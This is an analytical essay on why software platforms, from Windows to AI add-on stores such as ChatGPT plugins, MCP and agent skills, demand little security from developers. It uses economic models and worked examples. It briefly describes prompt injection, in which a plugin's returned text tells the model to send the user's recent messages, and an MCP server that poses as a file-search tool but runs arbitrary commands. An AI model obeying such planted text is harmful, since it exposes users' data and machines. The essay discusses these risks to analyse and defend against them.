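# Why platforms neglect security while they court developers, and whether AI plugin, agent and app stores do the same

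## Why did Ross Anderson think that shipping an insecure platform was rational?

A software platform is a product on which outside developers build things for its users. Microsoft Windows is the standard example. Microsoft writes the operating system, other firms write programs for it, and people buy Windows largely to run those programs. The company behind a platform must decide how much security to demand of these developers, for instance whether a program may read every file on the computer or only its own. Strict rules protect users, but they give developers more work, delay their products and prevent them from building some things. These effects on developers are the platform's security burden.

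In 2001 Ross Anderson, a security engineer at the University of Cambridge, argued that a firm trying to establish a platform has sound commercial reasons to demand little security work from developers, even though the resulting product will be easy to attack. His argument helped to found security economics, the study of how incentives make systems insecure, and it is topical again now that AI assistants accept add-ons from outside developers.

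### The puzzle of Windows

Windows 95 and Windows 98 shipped with little or no security support. Windows NT, which Microsoft sold mainly to businesses, did have access controls (rules about which users and programs can access which files), but developers could easily get round them. Anderson noted in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that most NT applications either ran with administrator privilege or required dangerously powerful system services, so the controls were often irrelevant. A program with administrator privilege can alter anything on the machine, and so can an attacker who exploits a flaw in that program.

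In *Economics*, a chapter in the third edition of his textbook *Security Engineering* (2020), Anderson recalled that the hot topic of 2002 was why Microsoft sold such insecure software. Engineers knew how to do better, and people building systems for defence and healthcare made a serious effort at dependability. Microsoft also had no real competitors to put pressure on its budget.

Anderson's argument starts from network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as more users or developers join it. Once developers believed that the PC would outsell the Apple Mac, they wrote for the PC first and for the Mac later, if at all. The growing supply of PC software then gave customers a reason to buy PCs, so the PC did outsell the Mac.

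Software also has high fixed costs and low marginal costs. The first copy of a program may cost millions to produce and the next almost nothing. If two firms sell much the same program and compete only on price, they drive the price towards zero and neither recovers its investment, so each badly needs some other way to keep its customers.

That hold comes from lock-in, the cost of switching to a rival. *Economics* gives the example of a firm with 100 staff that has paid $150 a head for Microsoft Office, or $15,000 in all. If the firm could install a free alternative, convert its files and retrain its people for less than $15,000, it would leave. If switching would cost more than that, Microsoft can raise the price. The economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian concluded that a software company is worth the total switching costs of all its customers.

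Together, these make an early lead grow. Developers come for the users, users come for the programs, switching costs keep both in place, and the leader can serve everyone who joins at almost no extra cost. The winner is the first platform to pull ahead, which may not be the first to launch. Facebook had 40 or 50 rivals when social networks took off, and Myspace shows that a network can lose users as quickly as it gained them. Anderson admitted in 2001 that economists disputed parts of this theory, but said the simple version would do for his purpose.

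### The argument step by step

Anderson wrote in prose, but his reasoning fits into five steps:

1. Markets with network effects, high fixed costs and lock-in tend to end up with one dominant firm, so speed is worth a great deal.
2. The winner needs developers even more than it needs users, because users follow the programs.
3. Mandatory security makes developers' work harder.
4. When security fails, most of the cost falls on users.
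5. A vendor still in the race therefore does best to ship early with weak security and to fix it later.

The second step comes from the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, then at AT&T Labs. In *Smart and stupid networks* (1998), he argued that the Internet was succeeding, as the PC had, because it offered developers "an irresistible bargain" and concealed the burden on users. Anderson repeats Odlyzko's estimate that the support costs Microsoft pushed onto users, including time wasted while PCs started up and shut down, greatly exceeded the company's turnover.

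The word "mandatory" matters most in the third step, because security that developers can bypass makes no extra work for them. This helps explain Windows NT, where Microsoft could offer access controls to customers who wanted them without forcing developers to respect them. Anderson used the same reasoning to explain why nobody should expect a mainstream operating system to have a security-critical core small enough for testers to find all its bugs. Such a core would make applications harder to write, so the vendor would appeal less to developers.

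Anderson's argument leads to a policy that he attributed to Microsoft, which was to release a product quickly and "get it right by version 3". He considered this policy "perfectly rational behaviour in many markets where network economics apply", whereas cynics blamed a moral failing in Bill Gates. He also defended the more ordinary client who wants only as much security as a consultant can add to a product in one week for $10,000. "Rational" here means profitable for the vendor, not good for everyone else. If Anderson was right, a more scrupulous Gates would have changed little, because a less scrupulous rival would have won the developers instead.

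Anderson's explanation is persuasive, but he did not test it. He did not estimate how many developers a stricter Windows would have lost, and insecurity had other causes, including a purely statistical one that his own paper describes. If Windows 2000 has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find, an attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender who tests for ten million hours a year will find thousands, but will probably miss the one the attacker found. (Anderson put the defender's chance of finding that bug within a year at 10%, but his figures give about 1%.) Even a vendor that cared about security and had no competitors would face this problem. The incentive argument therefore explains design decisions, such as letting every program run as administrator, better than it explains the number of mistakes in a large body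 of code.

### Who bears the loss, and who can tell good from bad

The fourth step depends on an idea Anderson had met years earlier in banking. When an American customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks spent less on security than European ones, yet suffered much less fraud.

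Anderson had puzzled over this since the early 1990s. Varian suggested to him that it was a case of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will bear the loss. In *Information Security Economics* (2007), Anderson and Moore proposed that staff at British banks grew careless because they knew nobody would take customers' complaints seriously. They wrote only that this "may have been" the cause, and they were right to be cautious, since a comparison of a few countries can't exclude other differences between their banks. The comparison does at least show that a large security budget is poor evidence of good security.

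An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the party who causes it. Varian's example was a home computer that attackers take over and use to flood a company's website with traffic. The computer's owner might pay $100 for software to protect it, but would be unlikely to pay even $1 to stop it from being used against Amazon.

Safety would be profitable if users paid more for safer products. They don't, even though weak security hurts them, partly because they can't tell which products are safer. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 with used cars, and Anderson retold it with his own prices. In his version, a market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which is which, but buyers don't, so a buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so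 only lemons come to market. Buyers notice, and the price falls to $1,000.

In 2001 Anderson applied the lemons argument to security products such as firewalls, and to security certificates. The certificates were supposed to solve the problem, but under the Common Criteria, an international evaluation scheme, the vendor chose and paid the evaluator and could shop around for the most lenient one. Anderson and Moore connected the lemons argument directly to the platform race, which strengthens the case considerably. If users cannot recognise a secure platform, a vendor that builds one annoys its developers and earns nothing from its users in return. They added that sometimes even the vendor doesn't know how secure its software is, which makes the problem worse.

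### What happens after the race

The argument so far predicts that a firm fighting for a market will ship weak security, but Microsoft had already won its market. Anderson's later work with Moore also covers what a firm does after it wins. They argued that a vendor building its position starts with minimal protection, designed so that end users carry the costs. Once dominant, it may add more security than users need, in a form that keeps customers from leaving.

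Web encryption is an example of platforms pushing the work of security onto users. Microsoft and Netscape adopted the SSL protocol in the mid-1990s while they fought over the browser market. SSL left users to judge whether to trust a website's certificate, which most had no way of doing, and phishing followed. A competing protocol, SET, would have required banks to issue a certificate to every customer who wanted to shop online, which would have cost too much.

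*Economics* sums up the sequence for consumers as "poor security, then security for someone else". Developers go through something similar. Writing for the platform is easy at first, but they face more requirements once they have committed to it. Part of this was already in the 2001 paper, which described printers that quietly dropped from 1,200 to 300 dots per inch when they detected a rival's toner cartridge. It also treated Microsoft's Passport, a single login for many websites, as an attempt to control web servers and shopping data.

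Windows is the main example. Its predecessor, MS-DOS, had no protection, and Anderson judged Windows 95 dreadful and Windows 98 only slightly better. Then, according to *Economics*, customers became so annoyed that in 2003 Gates halted development until every engineer had taken a course in secure coding.

The year is wrong. Gates announced the new policy in a memo to all staff, and the copy that The Register printed is dated 15 January 2002. On 20 February, Microsoft (2002) published an interview in which Craig Mundie, a chief technical officer, said that more than 8,500 Windows developers were going through security training that month and would then review the Windows source code. Steve Lipner, who helped run the effort, recalled shutting down the Windows division "for February and March of 2002" in Infosecurity Magazine's interview *Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. The mistake may come from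 the name of the product the engineers were working on, Windows Server 2003.

The correct date puts the halt a few months after the Code Red and Nimda worms and the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Mundie named all three as reasons customers had changed their priorities. This fits half of the second stage. Microsoft did tighten security after it had won, but it did so under pressure from customers, who got much of the benefit. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) reported that in the two years after the release of Windows Server 2003, Microsoft had to issue only one security bulletin for its web server, which concerned a component that was off by default. Lipner and Howard were describing their own employer's work, and they conceded that the samples were small.

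The evidence for lock-in as a motive is thinner. Anderson cites the researcher Peter Gutmann, who found that much more effort had gone into protecting premium video in Windows than into protecting users' credit card numbers. His other main example is Trusted Computing, a plan by Microsoft, Intel and others to put a security chip in every PC and change Windows to match. A file's creator, rather than the computer's owner, could then have controlled the file, which would have made it much harder to leave Microsoft Office. But the best example of the second stage never took effect, because Microsoft could not make the scheme work and shipped Windows Vista without it, as Anderson (2012) conceded in *Security Economics*.

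Gates wrote in his memo that Microsoft had made its products attractive in the past with new features and "by making our platform richly extensible", but that from now on, in a choice between features and security, "we need to choose security". With the first remark he came close to admitting what Anderson had alleged a month before. Yet he applied the new rule to every kind of software Microsoft made, and gave first place to .NET, a new platform whose development tools the company launched only the following month. On Anderson's reasoning, that was exactly when Microsoft should have gone easy on developers. Perhaps the worms had made insecurity so visible that buyers could at last tell secure products from insecure ones. Or the memo may have been only talk. The Register called it a "PR smokescreen" and observed that one simple fix to Outlook had taken "years of grinding public humiliation".

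Both later texts cite Symbian, an early operating system for mobile phones, as another example of the pattern, alongside IBM's mainframes. Neither gives details, so the Symbian example should be treated as a claim that could be checked. The evidence for the two-stage account comes from Windows.

### Where the idea came from

Anderson credited others with the economics behind his argument. In his 2012 retrospective, he traces it to a dinner in May 2000 with Hal Varian, who gave him *Information Rules*, the book on network markets that Varian had written with Shapiro. Odlyzko had already remarked that Microsoft and the Internet succeeded by appealing to developers, and Anderson wrote that extending this to security "was obvious once I'd read Hal's book". He included the idea in the first edition of *Security Engineering*, took it to an operating systems conference in Banff in October 2001,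 and presented the paper that December to about 17 people. The first workshop on the economics of information security met at Berkeley the following June.

The 2001 paper cites Shapiro and Varian, Odlyzko and Akerlof. It does not cite Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole, whose paper came out only in 2003. They are the economists most closely associated with the theory of two-sided markets, in which a platform must attract two groups that each value the other's presence. Anderson had described the phenomenon without naming it, pointing out that shops accept credit cards because customers carry them, and vice versa. Anderson and Moore used the term in passing in 2007, remarking that "markets can be two-sided", and *Economics* later treated it more fully, with examples from newspapers to phones. One can therefore tell from the original argument which group a platform should favour, but not how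 far, or when favouring developers would stop being worthwhile.

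## When does it pay a platform to spare developers the cost of security?

Anderson identifies developers as the group to court, but a platform can court them in many ways, such as offering money or free tools, or demanding little of them. Weak security is worth choosing only if the developers it attracts bring in more than the operator loses on users. Working out when that happens requires a model of a business that earns money from both developers and users.

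### How a platform divides its charges

The best-known model is in Rochet and Tirole's *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2003). It starts from the observation that a platform must choose how to divide its charges between the two sides as well as how much to charge in total. Newspapers, for example, charge readers little and earn their money from advertisers. In the paper's survey of business models, operating systems subsidise application developers and profit from customers. The survey counts development tools, support and functionality as subsidies, so a subsidy need not be cash.

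Microsoft settled Windows' programming interfaces three or four years in advance, which was expensive, and spent heavily on helping developers. IBM, whose OS/2 competed with Windows, treated developer kits as a source of profit and sold them for about $600. Rochet and Tirole had no hard data on what Microsoft made or lost on developers, and said they were repeating the industry's conventional wisdom.

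Sony, Sega and Nintendo, by contrast, sold their video game consoles at a loss and charged developers fixed fees and a royalty on every game. Nintendo at first also built a chip into its console that blocked any game whose cartridge lacked a matching chip. A platform can therefore attract developers while charging them and controlling what they ship, though Sony's cheaper and easier development kit did help it beat its rivals. Anderson's claim that developers come first describes operating systems better than it describes platforms in general.

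Rochet and Tirole's simplest case is a monopoly that charges both sides for each transaction, for instance each time a user runs a developer's program. Its profit is

profit = (p_B + p_S − c) × D_B(p_B) × D_S(p_S)

Here p_B is the price a user (the buyer) pays per transaction, p_S is the price the developer (the seller) pays, and c is what the transaction costs the operator. D_B(p_B) is the share of users willing to pay p_B, and D_S(p_S) is the share of developers willing to pay p_S. The formula multiplies the two shares because each transaction needs both a user and a developer. If a tenth of developers leave, the operator loses a tenth of its transactions, even if every user stays.

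The most profitable prices satisfy p_B/η_B = p_S/η_S, where p is the price charged to each side and η (eta) is that side's elasticity, the percentage of it that leaves when its price rises by one per cent. The operator adjusts the split between the two prices until a one-cent rise would drive away the same fraction of either side. The side with the higher elasticity gets the higher price, which looks backwards, but each elasticity is measured at the price the operator ends up charging, and a one per cent rise in a tiny price drives almost nobody away.

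Suppose c is 0.2 and the share of each side that joins is 1 − p, where p is the price that side pays. The operator then charges users and developers 0.40 each. If developers are twice as sensitive to price, so that their share is 1 − 2p, the operator charges users 0.57 and developers 0.07. A platform "subsidises" developers in this sense, and it would do so even without a race or a rival.

### A security rule as part of the price

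The example here adds a security rule to Rochet and Tirole's benchmark, where it fits easily. It is not a result of their paper, which does not discuss security.

Suppose that, per transaction, a security rule costs developers s in extra work, costs the operator k to enforce, and adds safety that users value at v. Users are then willing to pay v more, and developers s less. If the operator can adjust both prices, the rule has the same effect on profit as changing the cost of a transaction from c to c + k + s − v. The rule therefore raises profit if and only if v is greater than s + k.

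Suppose c = 0.2, s = 0.1 and k = 0.05, the share that joins on both sides is 1 − p, and the rule is really worth 0.3 to users.

| | User price | Developer price | Share of each side that joins | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.40 | 0.40 | 60% | 0.216 |
| Rule, users see its full value (0.3) | 0.65 | 0.25 | 65% | 0.275 |
| Rule, users see a value of only 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 57% | 0.182 |

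Having to attract both users and developers does not by itself make a platform neglect security. When users see the full value of security, the operator charges them more and uses some of the money to cut the developers' price by 0.15. The strict rule costs developers only 0.10, so more of them join than would without it.

In the bottom row, the rule protects users just as well as before, but they can't tell, so they won't pay for it and the operator does better to drop it. This is the lemons problem again, but here the rule pays for the operator only if users perceive at least half of its true value (0.15 out of 0.3).

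The operator partly controls how much users can see. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (2025) models an online marketplace with honest and dishonest sellers. In the model, the platform often earns most by making its reputation signals less accurate, especially those about bad sellers, and buyers and honest sellers tend to lose as a result. *Quality Selection in Two-Sided Markets* (2019) gives conditions under which a platform maximises revenue by removing some of its worst sellers and disclosing nothing about the rest. An operator might therefore do some vetting for purely commercial reasons and still leave users unable to tell a careful developer from a careless one.

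The example understates the drawbacks of strict rules because it treats security as a cost per transaction. A security review costs a developer about the same whether ten people use the program or ten million, so a real rule would be hardest on small and new developers, whom a young platform needs most.

### Adding the race

So far the operator has considered only present profit, and could offset a strict rule by charging developers less. A platform in a race may already be charging them nothing. Suppose the developer price is zero and users see the rule's full value of 0.3. Without the rule, every developer joins, the operator charges users 0.60, and profit is 0.160. With the rule, a tenth of developers stay away, but the operator can charge users 0.775, and profit rises to 0.248.

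The operator should keep the rule if it considers only present profit. But developers who join now attract users later. Suppose having every developer on board is worth W in future profit, and losing a tenth of them to the rule loses a tenth of W. The rule then raises present profit by 0.088 but reduces future profit by 0.1 × W, so the operator drops it once W exceeds about 0.88, or five and a half times its present profit without the rule. The operator does this even though users see the rule's full value and would pay for it.

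That threshold depends heavily on how the market tips. If losing a tenth of developers means losing the market, the operator drops the rule once W exceeds 0.088, just over half its present profit. Anderson's argument is therefore strongest where a small early lead decides who wins the market. If users see a value of only 0.05, the rule cuts present profit to 0.144, so the operator drops it whatever the future is worth.

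This reasoning has a gap, though, because the operator could pay developers the 0.10 that the rule costs them. No developer would then leave, and the operator's present profit would still be 0.226, more than the 0.160 it earns with no rule. An operator that can pay developers for security work never needs to drop a rule that users value this highly, however large the prize.

So the race produces neglect only if something prevents such payments. Payment per transaction invites developers to fake transactions. Money is also a poor substitute for time when developers are racing each other, and it does little for a developer whose product the rule forbids. Good security tools would avoid some of these problems because they reduce the burden of security directly.

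Rochet and Tirole's results also complicate the second stage of Anderson's account, in which the winner tightens its rules. They found that when some users are captive, a monopoly charges users more and developers less, because each developer brings in more money. The two sides are symmetric in the benchmark, so captive developers should have the opposite effect. If Anderson is right that developers face more demands after the race, the reason must be that developers are captive, because captive users alone would make the operator more generous to developers.

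### Security as a reason for users to stay

The economist Daniel Arce offers the strongest formal challenge to Anderson. Anderson's reasoning implies that one platform should take the whole market, yet Windows coexists with Apple's system and Linux, and Android with iOS. In *Cybersecurity and Platform Competition* (2019), Arce proposed that security can keep such rivals in the market.

In his model, two platforms with network effects compete for users. Security is the probability that an attack fails. If an attack succeeds, the platform becomes less valuable to everyone on it. Suppose the larger platform is worth 10 to a user and the smaller one 8, and a successful attack reduces either to 2 (the numbers are only illustrative). If the larger platform stops 70% of attacks and the smaller one 95%, their expected values are 7.6 and 7.7, so the smaller platform's better security makes up for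 its smaller network.

Two competing platforms both survive if no user gains by switching, neither platform could profit by changing its security to win one more user, and neither makes a loss. If neither offers any security, one of them takes the whole market. Each platform's security also rises with its rival's, which is nearly the opposite of a race to the bottom. But a small platform can't spend more on security than it earns. Arce suggested that Linux, as a nonprofit, could go further than Apple in competing with Windows on security.

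Arce assumed a fixed set of users who each choose one platform and take its level of security into account. None of this fits AI assistants very well:

- **A fixed set of users.** Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to many language models, and found that some new models mainly attract new users while others take demand from competitors. Where newcomers matter most, keeping existing users is only part of the contest.
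- **One platform each.** Fradkin also found that multihoming was common among apps on OpenRouter, though customers of such a marketplace are probably likelier than most to mix models. In a questionnaire reported in *LLMartini* (2025), a paper about a tool for combining models, 93% of respondents used two or more. But Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that most firms concentrate their use on a single model, even though the share using several has grown. All three studied the use of models, which is easier to spread around than an assistant with a person's files and add-ons attached.
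- **Known security.** A large company's IT department may be able to compare two assistants. An ordinary user can hardly do so, least of all when the danger comes from an outside developer's add-on.

Arce noted that multihoming would make monopoly less likely, which supports his conclusion that rivals can coexist. It does not obviously improve security, because it strengthens one part of Anderson's argument and weakens another. Rochet and Tirole found that when users multihome, platforms compete harder for the other side of the market, here developers. A developer can ignore an expensive platform if its users can be reached elsewhere, just as merchants found it easier to refuse American Express once its cardholders also carried Visa. Rochet and Tirole added that better development kits can lead developers to neglect rival platforms, and a light security burden could presumably do the same.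 But when users move freely, a platform's current lead is less valuable later, which lowers W.

A more basic problem with using Arce against Anderson is that in Arce's model the operator pays for security and developers pay nothing. That fairly describes fixing bugs in an operating system, but it leaves out the mandatory burden on developers that Anderson's argument depends on. Arce showed that users can give a platform a reason to be secure, but not that this reason outweighs the risk of losing developers.

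### Does competition raise or lower investment?

Economists who have modelled security investment more generally find that the answer depends on how firms earn their money. In *A Model of Information Security and Competition*, De Cornière and Taylor (2024) model two rival firms, hackers who prefer larger targets, and users, only some of whom (the "savvy" ones) can observe security.

If the firms compete on price, both invest too little in security because they don't bear all of their users' losses and because good security would start a price war. Hackers go where the users are, so each customer a firm wins makes it a more attractive target and its product slightly worse. That weakens the firms' incentive to cut prices, and good security removes this effect.

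Competing firms protect users even less when more of those users are savvy, because only savvy users' demand responds to the threat of hacking. Suppose the hackers' gain, the losses to firms and users, and the cost of security are all set to 1. By de Cornière and Taylor's formulas, the socially best level of protection is then 0.60, meaning that 60% of attacks fail. Competing firms choose 0.40 if no users are savvy and 0.33 if all are.

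This result differs from the worked example, where making security visible solved the problem, because the example had only one operator. De Cornière and Taylor likewise found that a monopoly that sells to everyone, including savvy users, can choose the efficient level of security because it recovers the value of security through its price. They also found that savvy users can raise investment when security brings new customers into the market instead of moving them between rivals. That version of the model may fit a young, growing market better, although firms in it still invested too little.

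Firms funded by advertising, by contrast, don't compete on price, so they use security to win savvy users. Competition therefore raises their investment in security, sometimes above the efficient level. A free AI assistant with advertisements resembles these firms, while one sold by subscription resembles firms that compete on price. There is little evidence from real markets, and it is mixed. De Cornière and Taylor cite one study in which software firms facing more competition released security patches faster, and another in which web browser vendors facing more competition released them more slowly.

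*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single AI provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Both the provider and the firms can pay for safety training. The firms bear the cost of accidents, and the provider benefits from safety only through the fees it negotiates.

Competition pushes these firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because part of what each firm gains from being safer comes at its rivals' expense. But competition also shrinks every firm's profits, and with them the return on safety. Tsoy's formulas imply that with moderately similar products (a substitutability of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), going from two firms to five cuts each firm's incentive to invest by about a third in absolute terms, even though that incentive rises from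 1.3 to 2.3 times the industry's optimum.

The provider may invest too little in security because it captures only part of the benefit. But its investment protects every firm at once, so when there are enough firms, the provider can profit from investing so much that the firms don't need to invest at all. This also spares developers the cost of security, and it leaves users no worse protected.

Tsoy's results concern ordinary errors, not catastrophic ones, and they assume that firms pay for their own accidents. In Anderson's account, users bear most of that cost. If the same is true here, firms lose most of their reason to invest, and competition can't restore it.

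### When Anderson's prediction should fail

Outside a race, a single operator that can adjust its prices should demand security as soon as users can see its value and that value exceeds what the rule costs developers and the operator together. During a race, visible security is not enough. At least one of these conditions must hold as well:

- **The operator can pay developers for the work, or do it for them.** It then keeps both the rule and the developers. This is easier when security means using a safe tool than when it means waiting for a review or giving up a product.
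- **A lead today is worth little tomorrow.** If users and developers can leave easily, there is no large future profit to justify weak security now.
- **Developers have nowhere easier to go.** A rule drives few of them away if rival platforms impose it too, or if they can't reach the same users elsewhere.
- **The operator pays when users are harmed.** With enough liability, strict rules can pay even if users cannot judge security at all. Hua and Spier (2025), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, found that when harmful firms on a platform can't pay for all the damage they do, making the platform liable for the rest gives it more reason to audit and block them. The size of the liability matters: de Cornière and Taylor found that where firms compete on price, a fine must exceed users' losses to bring investment up to the efficient level. Merely dividing existing liability differently may do nothing,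 since in Tsoy's model the provider passes its share on to the firms through higher fees.

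## Did AI platforms ask less of developers as they competed for them?

OpenAI has opened three stores for ChatGPT add-ons since 2023 and has checked submissions to all of them. The two formats that have spread fastest since then, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and agent skills, came from its rival Anthropic, and neither required any checks. The record therefore supports Anderson for some platforms and contradicts him for others.

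### Plugins and custom GPTs

ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI launched in March 2023, let ChatGPT call outside services, for example to search for flights. The developer set up a web service and wrote a specification file listing every operation ChatGPT could request and the form of each input. The developer also wrote a manifest file with the plugin's name, contact details and a description for the model. When a user switched on a plugin, ChatGPT put this documentation in the model's prompt, and the model could then request the listed operations. The developer's code ran on the developer's server, never on the user's computer.

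OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) called plugins a "safety-first method" of connecting models to the outside world. OpenAI began with plugins from a dozen companies, including Expedia and Slack, and put other developers on a waitlist. Its testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails and carry out prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material that a model reads and the model follows it as an instruction. For example, a restaurant plugin might return a list of free tables along with a sentence telling the model to send the plugin the user's recent messages.

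Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, report that every plugin had to pass automated and human checks before OpenAI listed it. Few developers or users adopted plugins, and OpenAI shut them down on 9 April 2024. Li and colleagues blame the programming skill that plugins required, the restriction to remote services, and the lack of any way to describe a long procedure, but not the checks.

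By then OpenAI had a replacement, the custom GPT, which is a version of ChatGPT with its own instructions, reference files and tools. People could make one without programming, and they had made more than 3 million by the time the store opened in January 2024, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store*. To list a GPT, a builder needed a verified name or website, and the GPT had to pass human and automated review. OpenAI also promised to subsidize American builders by paying them according to how much people used their GPTs.

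GPTs could also call outside services through "actions", which did much the same job as plugins. OpenAI's current rules, in *Sharing and publishing GPTs*, require a privacy policy link for each public action. They mention automatic checks and, in some cases, an appeal, but not the human review of 2024. OpenAI doesn't audit how outside services use or store people's data, and in *GPTs in ChatGPT* it tells users to choose only services they trust.

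Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner examined ChatGPT's plugin system in 2023. According to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), they traced its privacy and safety problems to the use of plugins written by outside developers and to ChatGPT's reliance on descriptions in ordinary language. The plugin system has since closed, and the GPT Store soon will. Personal accounts can no longer create GPTs, and OpenAI has set 11 December 2026 as the standard date for retiring existing ones.

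### Two formats without a gatekeeper

Anthropic published MCP in November 2024 so that developers would not have to build a separate integration for each pairing of AI application and tool. Connecting 10 applications to 50 tools could once take 500 integrations, but adding MCP support to each application and each tool takes only 60 implementations.

A developer writes a program called an MCP server, which gives the application a list of operations and the form of their inputs, much as a plugin did. In both cases, the list doesn't limit what the developer's program can do. But a plugin's server ran on the developer's machine, while an MCP server may run on the user's computer, with the user's access to files. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) gives the example of a server that is described as a file search tool but can also run any command on the machine.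 Nobody has to approve an MCP server, and users typically install one straight from a public code repository.

Agent skills, which Anthropic introduced in October 2025, are easier still to write. A skill is a folder that needs only one file, a text file with a name, a description and instructions in plain language. The author can add scripts. At the start of a session, the agent reads the name and description of every installed skill. It reads a skill's full instructions only when a request seems to match that skill, and opens other files only if the instructions refer to them. If the instructions call for a script, the agent runs it and receives the output but not the code.

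A skill's author can list the tools it needs, but the specification doesn't require any product to enforce the list. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies it, while Anthropic's kit for building agents ignores it. The user approves a skill once, based on its description, and that approval covers all later sessions even if the author rewrites the skill.

The major community marketplaces require no security review before publication, according to Li and colleagues. In early 2026 a developer needed only one text file and an account more than a week old to publish on ClawHub, the main marketplace for the OpenClaw agent. Anthropic does moderate its own collection of skills.

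### OpenAI's current directory

In December 2025 OpenAI began accepting outside developers' apps for ChatGPT (TechBriefly, 2025). In 2026 it merged the app directory with the one for Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI again calls the packages plugins, although they have little in common with its 2023 plugins. A "directory plugin" consists of skills, an MCP server or both.

OpenAI therefore builds on the same two formats, but asks far more of developers who want a public listing. OpenAI's *Submit plugins* requires them to:

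- verify their identity as a person or a business, and prove that they control the server's web domain;
- label every tool according to whether it only reads data, can do irreversible damage, or can affect the public internet;
- supply five test cases that should succeed and three that the plugin should decline, with a working demo account if users have to log in;
- publish a privacy policy.

OpenAI scans the skills for security problems and reviews the whole submission before the developer can publish it. The server must have a public web address. A plugin whose server runs on the user's computer can't be published, though people can make one for their own use. Since June 2026 users have also been able to choose whether connected apps must always ask permission or ask only before they change something.

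After OpenAI approves a plugin, the developer can still change what its server does, because OpenAI keeps a copy of each tool's definition but not of the server's code. *ClawHub Security Signals* cites an earlier study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's Alexa that found the same problem. Users also can't easily tell which plugins are secure. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, the "OpenAI Verified" badge marks plugins that OpenAI has reviewed for "quality, reliability, and usefulness", and it doesn't replace an organisation's own security review.

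OpenAI has also simplified parts of the process. An earlier version of its rules, in *Plugins*, required developers to justify every tool label in detail, but the *Plugin guidelines* no longer include that requirement. Developers also once had to submit a new version for review whenever they changed a tool. Now the new definition goes live once it passes automated checks, according to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*.

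These changes save developers time, as Anderson would predict, but they don't simply weaken security. OpenAI now periodically rescans published tools, which can catch changes that a developer never submitted. It has also added rules to the guidelines, including a ban on using one general-purpose tool to hide several operations from reviewers.

Some of the strictest rules are about money. Directory plugins may sell physical goods but not subscriptions or digital products. They may not carry advertisements or charge people more for coming through ChatGPT. A platform that badly needed developers would be unlikely to forbid them to sell subscriptions. OpenAI can probably impose such rules because developers have few other ways to reach people inside ChatGPT.

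OpenAI still competes for developers. It publishes a guide to porting plugins written for Claude Code, and 9to5Mac reported that the company was introducing an open package format for skills and MCP servers. Both make it easier to build for ChatGPT as well as for a rival, but neither exempts developers from review.

| System | What the developer makes | Check before publication | Where the developer's code runs |
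|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugins (2023–24) | Web service, specification and manifest | Automated and human | Developer's server |
| Custom GPTs (store from January 2024) | Instructions and files, optional actions | Human and automated at launch; automatic checks in current rules | Outside server, for actions |
| MCP (November 2024) | Server program | None required | User's computer or a remote server |
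| Agent skills (October 2025) | Text file, optional scripts | None required by the format | Depends on the product |
| OpenAI's directory (from December 2025) | MCP server, skills or both | Identity check, scans and review | Remote server, for MCP tools |

### Is this a test of Anderson's claim?

The closest evidence on this question comes from Li and colleagues, who rated plugins, MCP and skills on nine points, including where code runs, whether an add-on must declare what it uses, and how hard it is to write. They judged plugins safe by design on every security point, MCP partly or wholly exposed, and skills exposed on all four points that the specification settles. They rated the difficulty of writing an add-on as high for plugins, medium for MCP and low for skills. Each system was easier for developers than the one before and protected users less. MCP and skills also spread quickly, which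 plugins had not done.

The ratings cover only three systems, though, and are the researchers' own judgments. The researchers seem generous to plugins, which they credit with keeping instructions structurally separate from data. The developer's description went into the model's prompt as ordinary text, and OpenAI's own testers had succeeded at prompt injection.

The trend also depends on which systems one compares. OpenAI reviewed custom GPTs even though they needed no programming. OpenAI's current directory is newer than agent skills and stricter than the GPT Store. Of the five systems, the first two to launch had review, the next two did not, and the latest did. Review depended mainly on whether the system was one company's store or an open format, and launch date explains little.

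### Were plugins simply not useful enough?

Plugins may have failed because they did too little, and the reasons Li and colleagues give for the failure mostly support this explanation. If it is correct, the failure is not evidence that security drives developers away.

The need for programming skill can't have been the only obstacle, because writing an MCP server requires it too. But unlike a 2023 plugin, an MCP server can serve many AI applications and work with files on the user's computer.

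But usefulness and light security are hard to separate here. Access to local files makes an MCP server both more useful and more dangerous. The specification that a programmer had to write for a ChatGPT plugin also limited the requests ChatGPT could make to the plugin. Plugin developers did carry the security burden Anderson describes, but it came more from the technical design than from OpenAI's reviewers.

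### Who would collect the prize?

In Anderson's account, a vendor tolerates weak security because it hopes to dominate the market later. Anthropic has handed MCP and the skill format to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. GitHub Copilot, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex all accept skills. A company that shares its format with its main rivals can't expect much lock-in from it, so it has less future profit to justify neglecting security.

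Two points weaken this objection. Anthropic launched skills in October 2025 and made them an open standard only in December, so it chose the original design while it still owned the format. It can also profit from a free format that makes its paid assistant more useful.

Open governance probably explains why the rules stay light. A specification has no staff to review submissions, so that job falls to marketplaces, and nobody can make them do it. A new security requirement takes effect only when the companies that make the agents build it into their products. The first company to do so would get complaints from developers whose skills stopped working, while its rivals carried on as before.

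### How much of the weakness is unavoidable?

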